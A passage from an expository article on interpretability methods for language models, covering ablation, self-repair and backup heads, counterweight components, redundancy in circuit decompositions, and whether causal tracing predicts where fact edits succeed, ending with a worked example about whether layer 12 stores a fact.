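Small changes to a pair of components also give only a slight indication of what happens when both are removed. The researchers chose 43 pairs that seemed to work together in the bracket circuit, and 43 control pairs with the same types of component and the same distance between layers. They scaled both outputs of a pair by a few percent and measured the interaction curvature, which is the part of the joint response that neither component could produce alone. They compared this with the non-additive part of the pair's joint ablation effect over the course of training. The median correlation was about 0.16 for the circuit pairs and 0.05 for the controls, after adjusting for the Fisher information, the loss and the training step.

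### Self-repair

Later layers can also partly restore the prediction after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's top token, with the actual change in that score.

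The actual change after the ablation was often smaller than the direct effect. In the examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and MLPs in the late layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network has to learn to work without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they describe this as conjecture.

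Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair does not involve any other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If $S'$ is the divisor after the ablation and $z$ is a token's original score, the score changes by

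$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d ,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling by only 2 percent has made up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30 percent of self-repair.

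### Finding the backup heads

In the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

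Their method looks for backups by measuring the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of heads already removed. It ranks candidates by how much this effect grows. In the example of $\min(1, a+b)$, the effect of removing the second head grows from 0 when the first is present to 1 when the first is gone. The number of model runs is proportional to the number of candidates, so the method takes far less compute than testing every combination.

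In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets most like the name-movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers lowered the figure to 40 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This control is stricter than removing random heads because it rules out the possibility that any equally damaging ablation would expose the same backups. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

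### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like repair after an ablation was already happening before it. If a later component always opposes a signal, removing the signal also removes the opposition. For example, if one head adds 1 to a score and a later MLP always subtracts 70 percent of what the head adds, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.3, and a researcher who expected a drop of 1 would conclude that the model had repaired 70 percent of the damage.

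They asked four chat models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only removing these neurons' signal, they varied it with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Between these limits, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

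$$c(\lambda) = c_0 + \gamma\lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and singular directions, and 68 had a slope $\gamma$ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the intact model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

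A backup can also produce a straight line, so the line alone does not prove that a component is a counterweight. In the example of $\min(1, a+b)$ with $b = 1$, the second head contributes $1 - a$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1. This is a straight line with a slope of −1, although the second head never opposes the first. The two kinds of component differ in the intact model, where a counterweight lowers the score and a backup contributes nothing. The Gemma component is clearly a counterweight by this standard. Models may contain both kinds, so the two explanations of self-repair are compatible.

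### Redundancy in a targeted decomposition

Redundancy is a particular problem for a targeted decomposition, which extracts only the subcomponents that a model uses on chosen text. If two heads do the same job, one is enough to reproduce the predictions, and the importance penalty is lower when the other is left in the catch-all component. Even adversarial ablation would not reveal the omission, because $\min(1, 1+b)$ is 1 for any non-negative $b$.

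Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for hidden copies by removing a subcomponent from the extracted circuit and then from the full model. If the catch-all contains a copy, removal should do much more damage in the circuit than in the full model. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by more than 0.2 nats in the circuit but by less than 0.1 nats in the full model.

To check that the test works, researchers built a small model with deliberate redundancy. It has two attention layers and copies a number from one position to the next. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other so that either could do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged those whose duplicates the decomposition had missed.

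The test found no sign of missing copies in the decomposition of "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", but it flagged some subcomponents in the decomposition of CSS code. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this evidence preliminary. The test covers only a small share of subcomponents, because it works only when the full model compensates almost completely. A hidden copy is a serious problem for anyone trying to erase knowledge from a model, because deleting every subcomponent in the circuit could leave the knowledge intact.

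### Other inputs and other seeds

A part can seem unimportant because the test text never uses it fully. Suppose a head writes 5 when some feature is present and 2 otherwise, and the feature never occurs in artificial strings of brackets. On those strings the head always writes 2, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. If the feature is present half the time in natural text, the average there is 3.5, so the replacement turns both 2 and 5 into 3.5 and removes the information about whether the feature is present.

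The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B show a similar pattern. When Ji and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages at each position, the bracket margin fell by 3.9 percent on artificial strings and by 12.8 percent on natural text. Setting the outputs to zero instead halved the margin on artificial strings. Most of what the heads contribute on artificial strings is therefore the same for every string. Removing the bracket subspace lowered accuracy from 60.1 to 20.9 percent on artificial strings and from 83.6 to 58.2 percent on natural text, so the subspace carried over to natural text reasonably well.

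Repeating an analysis with new random seeds can reveal redundancy as well as noise. If two heads are interchangeable and a method keeps one of them at random, the result of a single run will look certain, but five runs would all keep the same head only one time in 16.

Retraining the model itself from a new seed tests whether the finding is specific to one network. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so the researcher has to describe the part by what it does. Gong and colleagues tried their method on eight other models from six families. In all eight, adding the heads it selected made the circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

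### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often edit a part to confirm what it does, but averaging the effect over ordinary text can hide side effects. An edit that shifts the predictions by 5 nats on one token in 1,000 has an average KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore reported the 99th percentile over more than 100,000 tokens, which is stricter but would still miss damage this rare. It is best to look for side effects in text closely related to the edit. After changing a model's answer about where Paris is, for instance, a researcher could check its answers about Marseille.

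A successful edit may also be weak evidence of where the model stored the original information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", until the model can no longer give the right answer. It then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

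They then used an editing method called ROME to install a false answer through a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, and repeated this at different layers. If facts had to be edited where they are stored, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

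Those percentages are small partly because ROME's average success score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

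They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from another. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 to the score for "Rome" changes the answer without altering layer 18. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted language model alignment methods to find the best possible edit at any given location. In one case where the evidence for a location had seemed strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

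*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation, but chooses where to edit by studying how the model recalls facts. In one experiment on Gemma-7B, a localised edit installed at least 96 percent of 16 new answers at all five learning rates. Accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same ranged from 70 to 97.5 percent. Training without localisation was more sensitive to the learning rate, and sometimes failed to install the answers or damaged other facts. The sample is small, but location may affect how reliably an edit works and how much it damages other facts, even if edits can succeed at many locations.

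### Predictions made before the intervention

Researchers can usually measure the same effect in many ways. Ji and colleagues gave each component 24 scores by combining two kinds of replacement, six output measures and two kinds of text. They reported all the comparisons, but a researcher who published only the best of 24 scores could support almost any explanation. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the measure and predicting the result beforehand.

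The prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. "Removing this head will make the model worse" is a weak prediction, because removing most heads does. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of subcomponents for "numpy" and "pandas", they expected the model to swap the completions "np" and "pd". Few other explanations of those subcomponents would predict that result.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their straight lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at one half and minus one half. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. This is a modest test, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, because other smooth curves through the same three points might also have predicted the values in between. They also found that the steepness of a component's line was related to how well its read direction matched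 the write direction of the main neurons. That relationship comes from the weights alone, but it does not predict whether the component will support the signal or oppose it.

### Judging the claim that "layer 12 stores this fact"

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher removes the MLP in layer 12 of a language model, and the probability of "Oslo" after "The capital of Norway is" falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The researcher concludes that layer 12 stores the fact. If the researcher skips any of the six tests, the results would support only a weaker claim.

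| Missing test | What the researcher could still claim |
|---|---|
| Random parts | Removing layer 12 damages this answer, as removing any MLP might. |
| Joint ablation | Layer 12 contributes to the answer, but other layers may hold the fact too. |
| Other inputs | Layer 12 matters for this sentence. |
| Other seeds | One analysis of one model pointed to layer 12. |
| Side effects | The answer needs something from layer 12, perhaps its general handling of country names. |
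| Advance prediction | Storage in layer 12 is one explanation that fits the results. |

The claim would have strong support if removing other MLPs did much less damage, and if no other layer became more important once layer 12 was removed. The effect should also appear in paraphrases and in repeated analyses. An edit to layer 12 should change the capital of Norway without changing the capital of Sweden. The researcher should be able to predict the edited model's answer to a question not used in the edit, such as where the Norwegian parliament meets.

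Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose that removing any other single MLP leaves the probability of "Oslo" above 0.80, and that removing layer 14 alone leaves it at 0.88, but removing layers 12 and 14 together lowers it to 0.01. Removing layer 12 alone lowers the log-odds by 3.6 and removing layer 14 alone lowers them by 0.2, but removing both lowers them by 6.8, so layer 14 must be compensating for the loss of layer 12. Suppose also that paraphrases give the same result, but the model can still complete "Oslo is the capital of" without layer 12, and that editing layer 12 changes the answer to "Bergen", but so does editing layer 8.

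The edits therefore add almost nothing to the case for layer 12. The ablations do support the narrower claim that the MLP in layer 12 helps this model get from "Norway" to "Oslo" and that layer 14 can partly replace it. They do not show that the model stores the fact only in layer 12, or that deleting it there would remove it from the whole model.
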